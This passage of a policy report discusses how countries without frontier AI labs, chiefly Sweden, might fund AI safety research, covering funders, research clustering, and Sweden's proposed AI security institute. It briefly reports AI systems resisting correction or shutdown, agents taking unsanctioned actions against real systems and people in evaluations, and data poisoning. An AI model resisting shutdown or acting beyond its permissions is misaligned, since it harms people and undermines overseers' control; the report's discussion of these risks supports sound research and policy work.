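# How countries without frontier AI labs can influence AI safety research through funding

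## What does it mean to have no frontier lab, and what could funding influence?

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and very few countries have one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, while the risks affect every country. The risks it lists include help with making chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, and systems that resist correction or shutdown.

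Training determines much of what a model can do, and every product that other firms build on the model inherits those abilities. A government that deals with the model only as a finished product is acting after training has already set those abilities, and the developer is usually a foreign company that it can neither license nor tax. Many governments in this position still have research budgets and good universities. They can pay for research on the risks of advanced AI and hope that the results, the tools or the trained people reach the labs.

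### What AI safety research covers

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Alignment research is the part of it concerned with making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight. For example, an alignment researcher might look for a way to train a model to let an operator switch it off halfway through a task.

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, published an account of tests that went wrong. According to Schwab and colleagues, it recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

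Interpretability researchers look inside a trained model. They might search for an internal signal that appears when the model gives an answer that conflicts with what it has learned. Security researchers study how attackers could steal a model or tamper with it, for instance by planting doctored examples in its training data. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence for governments, cites some research suggesting that this attack, known as data poisoning, takes relatively few resources whatever the size of the model. Governance researchers study rules and institutions. In the study by Schwab and colleagues, for example, five researchers read laws, guidelines and strategies and recorded who must do what.

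AI safety research has no sharp boundary. Discrimination by a hiring system is a harm from AI, but many people who work on it would call their subject AI ethics or responsible AI rather than AI safety. A ministry that announces money for "trustworthy AI" may be funding either kind of work, so the amount announced is a poor guide to how much AI safety research will follow.

### Who does the work, and who pays

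Companies, universities, non-profits and states all produce AI safety research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) assembled a collection of AI safety papers using a list of 35 labs as well as individual authors. The organisations it names include Anthropic and Meta, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, and the UK AI Security Institute.

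Companies and states fund safety research both inside and outside their own organisations. Frontier labs pay their own safety staff, and companies also fund outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, quotes Amazon's description of its research awards and its joint centres with American universities. States fund research through research councils and institutes. The UK AI Security Institute does research and also gives grants. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, lists it as a funder alongside three private ones.

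Philanthropists provide an unusually large share of the funding for a field this important. The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are often best guesses, ranks Coefficient Giving as by far the largest funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly spends the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Swiss non-profit Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, though not all of it for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, has typically given $30–40 million a year in about a hundred grants. The OpenAI Foundation, a newer funder, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its grantees depend partly on a frontier lab's financial success.

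A single non-profit may draw on several of these sources. FAR.AI reported more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. A government that wants to fund safety research has to ask what existing funders would have paid for anyway.

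Countries whose research capacity is mostly in universities have a stake in the debate over whether academia or industry does better AI safety research. In the interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a non-profit objected to the assumption that company scientists must know best because they are the best scientists. The manager's organisation funds student fellowships at universities, which in the manager's view offer ethical oversight and neutrality for research on human participants. Another interviewee suspected that people in AI safety are prejudiced against traditional academia and tend to think that little of the good work has come from it.

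### Where the line for a middle power runs

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what makes a country a "middle power". They have sorted countries by military and material strength, by regional influence, by conduct in international bodies, and by what the countries call themselves. Writers on AI have used the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop the condition of wealth, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI developers in their sample. They define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rules affect how others use frontier models.

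They count a jurisdiction as a host if published outside estimates indicate that, by 30 July 2026, a developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at the level that California's Senate Bill 53 treats as the frontier. That level is 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations over the whole of training. Only the United States and China qualify, and Britain, France and Canada are all classed as middle powers.

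Both halves of the test are open to dispute, starting with the headquarters. Google DeepMind was founded in London and still has its main base there, but Google bought it in 2014, for around $500 million according to Chatham House, the British institute for international affairs. Under a headquarters rule, its models are credited to the American parent. Chatham House also treats Britain as a middle power and argues that "just one" frontier lab founded in Britain could transform the country's prospects, which makes sense only if DeepMind no longer counts as British. Someone who counted researchers and offices instead would call Britain a host. The practical argument also fits Britain badly, since Parliament can tax and regulate an employer in London in ways that Sweden's parliament cannot.

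The compute threshold is just as contestable. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues class both countries as boundary cases because the compute estimates for the two firms fall below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, and a frontier threshold set at that level could include developers that the higher one excludes. Any fixed threshold can also become outdated, because the amount of computation used to train the leading models in one year may be ordinary two years later.

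In this report, a middle power is an advanced economy with research capacity and a state budget but no frontier lab. "Frontier" refers to a model's capability rather than a fixed threshold of training compute. The definition requires wealth because the question is what a government can buy with research money, so it excludes Kenya and Nigeria. It includes France and Canada because Mistral and Cohere train models that are less capable than the leading ones.

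Britain is hard to classify as a country with or without a frontier lab, and it is a poor model for countries such as Sweden. DeepMind has staff in London, and a British state institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Britain also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is in the same institute, according to the report's Office of the Chair. For most middle powers, Britain is more useful as a partner they can send money to or join in existing work, and it appears here mainly in that role.

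### Five things that research money could change

Research funding could change which questions researchers study, how many people study them, which methods and tools are public, what a government understands, and what frontier labs do. People often treat these effects as a single "influence", but each needs separate evidence.

Funding can perhaps most easily influence which questions researchers study. Companies now dominate frontier research, and *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate AI research concentrates on what happens before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. A public funder can pay for research that companies neglect. To claim credit, though, it must show additionality, meaning that the research would not have happened without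 the grant. This may be harder to show for alignment and testing, which companies already study, than for a neglected topic.

Fellowships, doctoral places and small grants can increase the number of people working on AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the smaller philanthropic funds, has given individuals and new projects grants of $5,000 to $200,000, and programmes such as MATS and SPAR pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. The number of new researchers is easy to report, but it doesn't show whether they would have entered the field anyway or whether their work is good.

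When one country funds public methods and tools, everyone can use them. *Math for AI safety* points to a public repository of open problems and to the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which Mario Brčić maintains. The Atlas collects proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a reader can trust a result without knowing its author. Singapore and India do something similar on a larger scale by publishing methods for evaluating AI systems and leaving others to apply them. It is easy to confirm that a method or tool has been published, but harder to establish that a frontier lab uses it.

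A government can also fund work that helps it understand AI. The International AI Safety Report draws on more than a hundred independent experts and has the backing of an advisory panel with nominees from over thirty countries and international organisations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* records that, for that update, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO held Australia's seat on the panel and four Australian organisations contributed. Middle powers have also invested in this knowledge at home. Schwab and colleagues found an AI safety institute or a similar evaluation body in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

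None of this shows that a frontier lab has changed its behaviour. A country can redirect research, train people, publish excellent tools and brief its ministers well without changing how any lab trains, tests or releases models. Schwab and colleagues report that, of those eleven evaluation bodies, only the European Union's AI Office has legal power to act on an evaluation's findings. Their study covers legal texts, not practice, so it cannot rule out influence by persuasion. A lab may also adopt a public test because the test is good, or hire a researcher trained by a foreign state.

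Showing such influence would require seeing a lab change what it does and tracing the change to the funded work, which outsiders often cannot do. At least twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, more than double the number a year before. These documents describe the tests and precautions the companies intend to apply. The Australian department's summary adds that implementation can be mixed and that outsiders find the commitments hard to verify.

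### Three routes for the money, and the Swedish case

A middle power can spend its money at home, on its own universities and institutes. It can fund researchers abroad, for instance through a grant to a non-profit or university group that already has the staff and contacts. Or it can join other countries in putting money or people into a shared fund, research agenda or institution. Spending at home should do most for a country's own expertise, while a grant abroad can reach an experienced team sooner. A collaboration should offer scale, but each country has to share decisions with its partners. The evidence for these expectations varies among the three options.

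Sweden, the main case, has no frontier lab. It had 10.6 million inhabitants at the end of 2025, according to Statistics Sweden's *Swedens population 2025* (2026). Schwab and colleagues do not include it in their sample, but Chatham House discusses it among the middle powers. Sweden spends heavily on research. In 2025 it spent SEK 241 billion, or 3.62 per cent of GDP, the second-highest share on record according to Statistics Sweden's *Research and development in Sweden* (2026).

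That share overstates the state's influence, because companies account for 74 per cent of the spending and universities and colleges for only 21 per cent. The amount the government itself can steer is closer to the SEK 46.5 billion it set aside for research and development in 2024. This was 3.29 per cent of the central budget, the lowest proportion since 2009, according to Statistics Sweden's *Government budget allocations for R&D 2024*. The government can also influence much of the rest of the research system, because it funds most of what universities do, according to the Swedish Research Council's *Swedish research in figures*.

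One per cent of Sweden's 2024 allocation would be SEK 465 million, or about $46 million at roughly ten kronor to the dollar. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund typically gives in a year, so Sweden could become a large funder of AI safety research without straining its budget. The sum is still small compared with spending on frontier labs. Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US federal government allocated to non-defence academic AI research in 2021.

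## Why does AI research gather in a few places?

Sweden has more AI researchers per inhabitant than the United States, yet no Swedish organisation trains frontier models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly survey of the field, bases the per-inhabitant comparison on data from Zeki, a firm that identifies "top AI authors and inventors" by their papers, datasets and models. In absolute numbers, the American group is 26 times as large as the Swedish one. A research cluster is a place with so many researchers and employers in one field that being there has advantages of its own. Those advantages depend on total numbers, so a small country can have plenty of talent for its size and still lack a cluster.

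### How concentrated AI research is

The table gives Zeki's figures for 2025. Net flow is the number of these people who moved to a country minus the number who left, as a twelve-month rolling average.

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Per 100,000 inhabitants | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 64.8 | +26.0 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58.1 | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 49.6 | +5.2 |
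| Canada | 31,450 | 76.2 | −7.1 |
| Australia | 14,540 | 53.4 | −1.8 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110.5 | +0.3 |
| Sweden | 8,520 | 80.6 | −0.6 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 109.5 | −2.6 |

India ranks second to the United States, with 50,460. Zeki does not cover China. The American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and the country's lead now depends mostly on people who are already there.

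Notable models come from even fewer places than researchers do. Stanford HAI counts them using a hand-picked list from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The list includes models that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or met other criteria. For 2025, it has 50 models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. Companies produced 87 of the year's 95 models, and universities on their own produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together account for 42. The list may not include every notable model, and it counts a model with authors in two countries for both.

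Private investment is even more concentrated. According to The Next Web (2026), investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. California alone received $218 billion, about three quarters of the American total. Quartz cautions that the Chinese figure greatly understates the country's spending, because state-run investment funds also put money into AI.

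Compute is harder to locate by country. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but it breaks the total down by chip designer, not by country. The closest geographic measure is the number of data centres. The United States has 5,427, followed by Germany with 529, the United Kingdom with 523 and China with 449. These figures ignore size, so a small server hall counts the same as a site built to train frontier models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all leading AI chips.

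Within the United States, AI work clusters in particular cities. *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), a study by the Washington research institute Brookings, ranked 195 metropolitan areas on 14 measures of talent, innovation and business use. Only San Francisco and San Jose reached the top tier. The Bay Area, which contains both, had 13 per cent of American job advertisements related to AI. Thirty metropolitan areas had two thirds of these advertisements, according to Brookings' *AI seems everywhere but regional readiness is uneven* (2025).

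AI activity was already concentrated in 2021, when Brookings' *The geography of AI* found that the Bay Area and 13 other metropolitan areas accounted for more than half of the US total, measured by such things as conference papers, patents, federal contracts and start-ups. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster…* (2023) found nearly a quarter of generative AI job advertisements in the Bay Area and over 60 per cent in ten metropolitan areas. The drop from a quarter to 13 per cent is not evidence of a decline, because the 2023 count covered only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, while the later one covered AI jobs of every kind. Those include jobs such as installing a chatbot at a bank, so frontier research is probably more concentrated than any of these figures suggest.

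### What keeps researchers and companies together

Economists have described the advantages of clusters since Alfred Marshall wrote about them in the 1890s. One advantage is a deep labour market. Suppose a specialist in training large models joins a start-up in Stockholm and it fails after a year. Perhaps one or two other employers in the city need her skills, and if neither is hiring, she has to change field or country. In San Francisco she could look for similar work without moving, which makes her more willing to join a risky start-up there. Founders benefit too, because they can hire specialists who already live nearby instead of persuading them to emigrate.

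The same labour market also draws people away from the places that train them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found this pattern within the United States some years ago. The eastern half of the country had 53 per cent of the top university programmes in AI, and the western half had 27 per cent. Yet San Francisco employed 27 per cent of the AI workforce, more than any other city, and drew 26 per cent of its talent from eastern universities. New York, Boston and the Washington–Baltimore area drew only about 5 per cent of theirs from the West Coast. A government that pays for doctoral places faces the same problem internationally, since graduates may leave to work abroad.

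Much of what AI researchers know is published late or never. Papers usually describe the method that worked and leave out those that failed. Some know-how is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but find it hard to write down. For example, a researcher may recognise that a training run is going wrong before the measurements clearly show it. Companies also keep some knowledge secret for commercial reasons. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them. For several of the largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withheld the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the length of training. Anyone who wants that knowledge has to work at one of these companies or, within the limits of confidentiality, talk to people who do.

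Compute affects location less directly. A large group of chips is expensive even when idle, so its owner needs enough researchers to keep it busy. Those researchers can log in from anywhere, and few live near a data centre, but they have a reason to work for the organisation that owns the chips, which decides where its offices are. Brookings argued in 2023 that cost, computing needs and scarce technical talent would keep the building of large general-purpose models in the established hubs. It also noted that adapting an existing model is much cheaper, so that work could spread. Compute is probably the advantage of a cluster that a government can most easily buy. Brookings recommended that the United States do so through a National AI Research Resource, a shared stock of computing power and data for researchers outside the richest companies.

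Investors tend to prefer companies they can visit. They want to judge the founders in person, introduce them to possible employees and hear early about trouble, which is easier within driving distance. California's share of American investment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Investors may have followed companies that were in California for other reasons, and a few very large funding rounds can dominate a year's total.

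Training a frontier model also takes a large team whose members depend on one another daily. Some prepare the data, while others write the software, keep the chips running or test the results. If a test turns up strange behaviour, the cause may be an error in the data or a recent software change, and costly chips can sit idle during the search. A manager who fears such delays has good reason to want the team in one building, even though colleagues can solve these problems by video call. Much safety research doesn't need such a team. Two people in any city with a decent internet connection can study the internal workings of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

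These advantages reinforce one another. When researchers leave a lab to start a company, they usually want to hire people they have worked with, so they stay in the same city. Investors there already know some of them. The investment pays for compute, which helps the company recruit. The city now has one more employer, which makes moving there less risky for other specialists. Staff who change jobs also bring what they have learned with them. Brookings cites work by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and his team, who found that most disruptive technologies of the past twenty years remained highly concentrated in the places where they began.

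A country that starts late has to supply several of these things at once, but a research grant supplies only one or two. Public money can still build research capacity outside the leading hubs. The 2021 Brookings study identified 21 metropolitan areas that owed their position in AI largely to federal research funding at their universities. It grouped them separately from the 13 areas that, with the Bay Area, led in AI activity, which suggests that a strong commercial sector doesn't automatically grow around funded research.

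### Does the place itself make people more productive?

A cluster may make researchers more productive, or the most productive people may choose to move there. The difference matters to a funder because, if the cluster itself raises productivity, every researcher Sweden persuades to stay in Stockholm will be less productive than if they had moved. If the cluster only attracts people who would have done well anywhere, they can do equally good work at home.

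In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) followed 109,846 American inventors and compared how much they patented with the number of other inventors in the same field and city. The ten largest clusters in computer science held 69 per cent of all American inventors in that field. The share was 77 per cent for semiconductors and 59 per cent for biology. Moretti concluded that inventors who moved to a larger cluster produced more and better patents.

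His main estimate was an elasticity of patents per inventor to cluster size of 0.0676. At that rate, doubling the size of a cluster raises the number of patents each inventor produces by just under 5 per cent, and a tenfold increase raises it by about 17 per cent. The gain for each person is modest, but it applies to everyone in the cluster.

The estimate accounts for lasting differences between inventors, so it doesn't merely reflect talented people living in big clusters. It could still be misleading if inventors move just as their careers take off, or if a local subsidy both attracts inventors and raises their output. Moretti tested for each possibility separately, but Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title, found serious errors in both tests.

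Moretti tested whether rising inventors were choosing large clusters by looking at their patenting in the years before and after a move. Patenting should jump after the move if the cluster causes the gain, but it should already be climbing beforehand if rising inventors seek out large clusters. Wiebe showed that Moretti's statistical model did not use the change in cluster size that comes from moving. When Wiebe built a model that did, he found no effect. He adds that the data may record some moves wrongly, which would push the result towards zero even if clusters do help.

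To address the problem of local subsidies, Moretti used an instrumental variable, a quantity that affects an inventor's output only through cluster size. He constructed it from changes in the number of inventors in other cities. Because of a coding error, the data were not sorted by city, so the program subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of comparing the same city's figures in successive periods. With the error corrected, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

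The *American Economic Review*, which had published Moretti's paper, accepted the comment. In *Moretti replication published in AER* (2026), Wiebe describes eight further problems, not all of which weaken Moretti's results. Moretti's finding that larger clusters produce better patents depended on a tiny number added to the citation counts before taking logarithms. With more common methods, patent quality falls as clusters grow. But the link between cluster size and the number of patents is much stronger in the largest clusters than Moretti reported. Wiebe concludes that the link may not be causal, which is weaker than saying that clusters have no effect.

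The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving had hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's work slightly because it relied on the paper in its housing policy grants. A ministry that wants to know how much a researcher loses by staying in Stockholm has no better estimate. The patents in the study also date from 1971 to 2007, well before today's AI companies, and patents are a poor measure of safety results that researchers share freely.

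### What researchers need to do in person

Even if working nearby helps researchers, they might get most of the benefit without living in the same city, by visiting one another or collaborating remotely on a project.

Patent citations are the oldest evidence on how far knowledge travels. A patent has to cite earlier inventions, and those citations show what its inventor built on. Stanford HAI finds that AI patents mostly cite others from the same country, a pattern that Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson documented for patents in 1993. The share of local citations is informative only when compared with the share expected from where people in the field already work. If most of the world's chip designers lived in one valley, most citations between chip patents would be local even if distance made no difference. AI citations also cross borders readily in some directions. American filings, for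 example, often cite Chinese patents despite the rivalry between the two countries. Citations suggest that inventors learn more from people nearby, but they can't show whether inventors need to live in the same city or only meet occasionally.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied what happens to scientists who lose an important collaborator. Productive scientists tend to work together by choice, so simply comparing scientists with and without star collaborators would exaggerate the benefit of having one. The economists avoided this problem by studying sudden deaths, which end collaborations without anyone choosing it. They found 112 eminent American life scientists who had died unexpectedly while still active in research, and followed their co-authors at medical schools, a total of 5,267 pairs of star and co-author. They matched these co-authors with similar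 scientists whose star collaborators had not died.

After the star died, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The drop was larger for those who worked on topics close to the star's. It was no larger for co-authors of stars with good connections to the main American funder of medical research, so lost influence over grants is an unlikely explanation. Physical distance mattered less than distance between research topics. The co-authors seem to have lost the ideas they had been getting from the star through joint work, often without sharing a workplace.

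This is encouraging for a country far from the main clusters, but everyone in the study had already worked with the star, so the study can't show how such partnerships begin. It also covers only established academics, not students, who may depend much more on daily contact with a supervisor.

In *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat followed 9,483 leading life scientists and looked at citations to work published before a scientist changed institution. Scientists at the old location went on citing the articles almost as much as before, but citations involving patents fell. This suggests that scientists can build on published work without its author nearby, but that using it in new technology depends more on personal contact. If the same holds for AI, a Swedish paper could reach researchers everywhere and still have little effect on how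 engineers at a frontier lab build their models.

*How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) examines how scientists form partnerships across distance. A scientist's ideal collaborator is probably in another city, because most people are, but working with her takes time and money. When the low-cost carrier Southwest Airlines opened a route between two American cities, travel between them became cheaper for reasons unrelated to the scientists at either end. The study used records of more than 20,000 academics, mainly chemists, from 1991 to 2013 to compare pairs of scientists whose universities gained a Southwest connection with pairs whose universities did not.

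Collaboration rose by between 30 and 110 per cent after Southwest Airlines arrived, depending on the estimate. *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018), a summary by the American research organisation NBER of its working paper, puts the increase at roughly half. Projects that were better, more novel or combined skills from different subfields became more common. Strong scientists in weak local environments gained the most, although women did not appear to benefit.

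A good alignment researcher at a Swedish university with few colleagues in the field is in a similar position to those chemists. A travel budget and a few weeks a year with a group abroad may help her more than another research position at home would. The comparison is imperfect because the study covers domestic flights, while Stockholm is nine time zones from San Francisco. The study also concerns partnerships between separate laboratories, and occasional visits would be a poor substitute for the daily coordination of a team training a frontier model.

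Only Moretti's result would have implied that researchers need to live in the cluster, and it has held up worst under scrutiny. The studies of collaborators and flights support funding shared projects and regular visits instead, at least for people who are already trained. None of the studies looked at AI research, where companies keep far more secret than university chemists do.

### Where AI safety researchers work

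Most people in AI safety work in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford or Washington. Smaller groups have formed in Boston, New York, Toronto, Singapore and Cambridge, England. People go to the San Francisco area for OpenAI and Anthropic, to Berkeley for a university centre and several non-profits in the field, and to London for Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Washington suits people who work on government policy.

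Many safety organisations are small, and some researchers have no employer. Shared offices like Constellation in Berkeley, Mox in San Francisco and LISA in London give them some of the benefits of working at a large company, such as colleagues to question over lunch and a chance to hear of results before publication. A new organisation can rent a few desks in one of these offices and find its first employees among the people working there.

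Some people in the field want similar hubs in more cities. Cities such as Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Montreal have large technology workforces but no comparable centre for AI safety. A hub could host new organisations, independent researchers, students and remote workers, and run seminars and local events.

The case for new hubs rests largely on people who can't move. A 24-year-old graduate can easily leave for Berkeley, but an experienced security engineer with a mortgage and children at school often can't, even if she is convinced that the work matters. Many AI safety jobs require or strongly favour living near an existing hub, so she works on something else. A local office might employ her or introduce her to colleagues with whom she could start an organisation. For a national government, people like her are a more promising group to fund than mobile graduates because they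 are less likely to emigrate.

Supporters also worry that researchers concentrated in so few places will think too much alike. The British and Californian communities already have somewhat different priorities, and each can challenge the other's assumptions. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* (2024) makes a related argument about AI in general and mentions a review of medical AI in which 71 per cent of the patient data used to train diagnostic models came from California, Massachusetts or New York. This is a reason to collect data more widely, but it is weak evidence that spreading researchers out would diversify their views. Researchers in Montreal and Berkeley can hold the same opinions if they read the same papers and apply to the same funders.

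The most serious objection is that a new hub could weaken the existing ones. Some of the people who join it would otherwise have moved to Berkeley or London, where they might have achieved more. Moretti's original estimate, though doubtful, allows a rough comparison of the losses and gains. Suppose the new hub has a hundredth as many researchers as the San Francisco area. With an elasticity of 0.0676, each researcher would produce about 73 per cent of what they would produce in San Francisco. The field then loses 27 per cent of a San Francisco researcher's output for each person diverted, and gains 73 per cent for each newcomer who would otherwise not have worked on AI safety. On these numbers, the hub does more good than harm if it brings in slightly more than one newcomer for every three people it diverts.

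The true balance could be less favourable. Wiebe finds that the link is stronger in the largest clusters, which would increase the loss from each diverted researcher. The calculation also leaves out the value of easy contact with staff at frontier labs, and assumes that newcomers are as able as the people who would have moved. Still, the result depends much more on who joins than on the exact size of the cluster effect, so before paying for a hub, a funder should ask its likely members what they would do without it.

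Other objections are practical. Anyone who could build a good hub could probably do something else valuable with the time. An office needs members to be worth running, but a local community struggles to grow without a place to meet. Opening hubs only where a community already exists avoids empty offices, and by that standard Boston looks ready sooner than Seattle, but it would leave out cities where people are waiting for a reason to start one. A government could start more cheaply by renting a few university desks for people who already work on AI safety and paying for them to spend several weeks a year in London or Berkeley. If the desks fill up with people who had no plans to emigrate, the case for a permanent office becomes much stronger.

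## How far can a domestic programme go? The case of Sweden

Sweden has been building domestic AI research for more than a decade, though safety was never the main aim. Its largest effort is WASP, the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Programme, which began in 2015 and is the country's largest ever single research programme. Most of the money comes from a private donor, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. The government appointed a commission on AI in 2023 and adopted a new national strategy in 2026.

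### What WASP and the supercomputers have achieved

WASP has a budget of SEK 6.5 billion up to 2031. It aims to produce 600 PhDs and recruit 80 leading researchers to Swedish universities. According to the AI Commission (2024), the committee the government asked for proposals on AI, WASP had admitted more than 580 doctoral students by November 2024, and more than 140 had graduated. The universities had recruited 67 researchers internationally, and 80 companies and public authorities had taken part.

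The budget averages about SEK 400 million a year over sixteen years. The government's package for AI and data is not much larger, at SEK 479 million in 2026 and around SEK 500 million a year from 2027 to 2030, according to *A workshop, a factory and a bigger sandbox* (2025), a comment from the Swedish technology trade association TechSverige. The government therefore has to show that any new state programme for AI researchers pays for people whom the Wallenberg money would not have reached.

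After nine years, WASP had produced about a quarter of the PhDs it was aiming for. Doctoral training is slow, so this is not a sign of failure. A Swedish doctorate takes at least four years, and the universities first had to find supervisors and students. If Sweden admitted its first doctoral students in AI safety in 2027, they would graduate in 2031 at the earliest. Recruiting established researchers was quicker, and WASP had almost reached its target for them.

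Six hundred PhDs would equal about 7 per cent of the 8,520 AI authors and inventors that Zeki counts in Sweden. That is a substantial addition for one country, but it makes almost no difference to the American lead. WASP has not given Sweden a frontier lab either. Carl-Henric Svanberg, who chaired the Commission, wrote that Sweden had often produced world-leading companies early in previous technology shifts, but that he did not yet see this happening in AI. WASP's annual budget of about $40 million is tiny compared with a frontier lab's, so it would be unfair to blame the programme.

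Swedish researchers also have access, through the Wallenberg foundation, to Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University. The Commission warned that demand was growing for computing power both to train models, which can occupy a machine for months, and to run them, which requires answering many users within fractions of a second. It proposed a separate investment for each and estimated that all its proposals on computing power would cost SEK 1.5 billion over five years.

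The state is now paying part of the cost of Mimer, also in Linköping. Mimer is one of the European Union's AI factories, which offer computing power and support to companies, start-ups and researchers. An alignment researcher could use it to run experiments on open-weight models without leaving the country, but she would have to compete for time with people developing medicines or industrial software, because the government's plans for Mimer do not reserve a share for safety research.

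### A safety institute for SEK 30 million a year

The Commission delivered its roadmap in November 2024, more than seven months early, because its members thought the decisions were urgent. Its proposals would cost SEK 11.5 billion over five years and included a Swedish Institute for AI Security. The institute would have covered some of what English speakers call AI safety. Swedish uses one word, *säkerhet*, for both safety and security, and the largely machine-translated English version of the roadmap switches between the two.

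The Commission wanted an independent public authority whose main task would be to conduct and promote research on the risks of AI. The authority would publish a yearly report on the most important safety issues and write guidelines for developers and users. If its research showed that a feared risk was imaginary or exaggerated, it would have to say so openly. It could accept outside money, provided the donor had no influence over methods, results or publication.

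The institute would be close to KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, and to Cybercampus Sweden, a national centre for cybersecurity research and teaching. The Commission also wanted it to be able to host a laboratory for testing AI systems. A council with members from the armed forces, the intelligence and security services, universities and business would advise it. It would work with similar institutes abroad and partner with the large international companies that develop AI.

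The institute would cost SEK 30 million a year to run. A research fund of SEK 50 million would encourage other Swedish universities and research institutes to work with it. The Commission did not say whether the fund was a yearly sum, but its cost table suggests a single payment. The security proposals cost SEK 130 million in the first year and SEK 80 million in each later year. The later figure equals the institute's running cost plus SEK 50 million a year for AI and cybersecurity research at KTH, so the fund fits only in the first year. The institute and its fund would therefore cost SEK 200 million over five years, or 1.7 per cent of the roadmap's total.

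If each employee costs SEK 1.5 million a year including premises and equipment, SEK 30 million pays for about twenty people. That could be enough staff to follow the field, advise ministers and do good research on one or two topics, but not to test every major model in depth. The British government's autumn 2026 budget gave the UK AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the trade body techUK. At roughly 12.5 kronor to the pound, that would fund the proposed Swedish institute for about fifty years.

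It is uncertain how much alignment research the institute would have done. The Commission accepted that concerns about AI threatening humanity's existence had to be taken into account, but regretted that parts of the public discussion had focused on "speculative risks with very low probability". A director who shared that regret could have spent the whole budget on the risks of fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks without departing from the proposal.

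The roadmap's economic argument also favours work outside frontier development. The Commission divided the production of AI into five steps, from basic research through chips, models and platforms to everyday use. The early steps require a lot of capital, and the United States and China dominate them. The Commission thought most of the value arose in the later steps, where Swedish companies had their best chance. On this view, a frontier lab is mainly a supplier. The Commission complained that Google left the EU out of its Gemini launch in December 2023, and that Meta decided in 2024 not to release a new model in Europe. It asked Swedish negotiators and technical attachés to work against such delays.

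A government that fears losing access to foreign models has a reason to avoid strict demands on the companies that make them. Funding research carries much less of that risk, so it should suit a country with Sweden's priorities, but the Swedish government has done little of it.

### What became of the proposal

The Swedish government presented *Sweden's AI Strategy* (2026) on 20 February 2026 (AI Sweden, 2026). Its main goal is to make Sweden one of the world's top ten AI nations. AI Sweden (2026), the national centre for applied AI, welcomed the strategy's goals but said they would require substantial investment. The strategy does not provide for an AI safety or security institute or specify a sum for AI safety research. It says that worries about future existential risks "need to be taken seriously", but the rest of that passage is about guidance for individuals on using AI securely.

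The accompanying document, the Swedish government's *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*, lists decisions taken and measures planned. The government says these address major parts of the Commission's proposals, but they do not include the institute. The table compares four of the proposals that matter most for research with the measures in the action plan.

| Commission's proposal | Proposed cost | Measure in the action plan |
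|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Security and research fund | SEK 30 million a year, plus SEK 50 million | None |
| Research on AI and cybersecurity at KTH | SEK 50 million a year | Funding to establish Cybercampus, from the 2023/24 parliamentary session |
| Centres of excellence in AI | SEK 300 million a year | Clusters of excellence, with at least SEK 100 million a year planned for AI |
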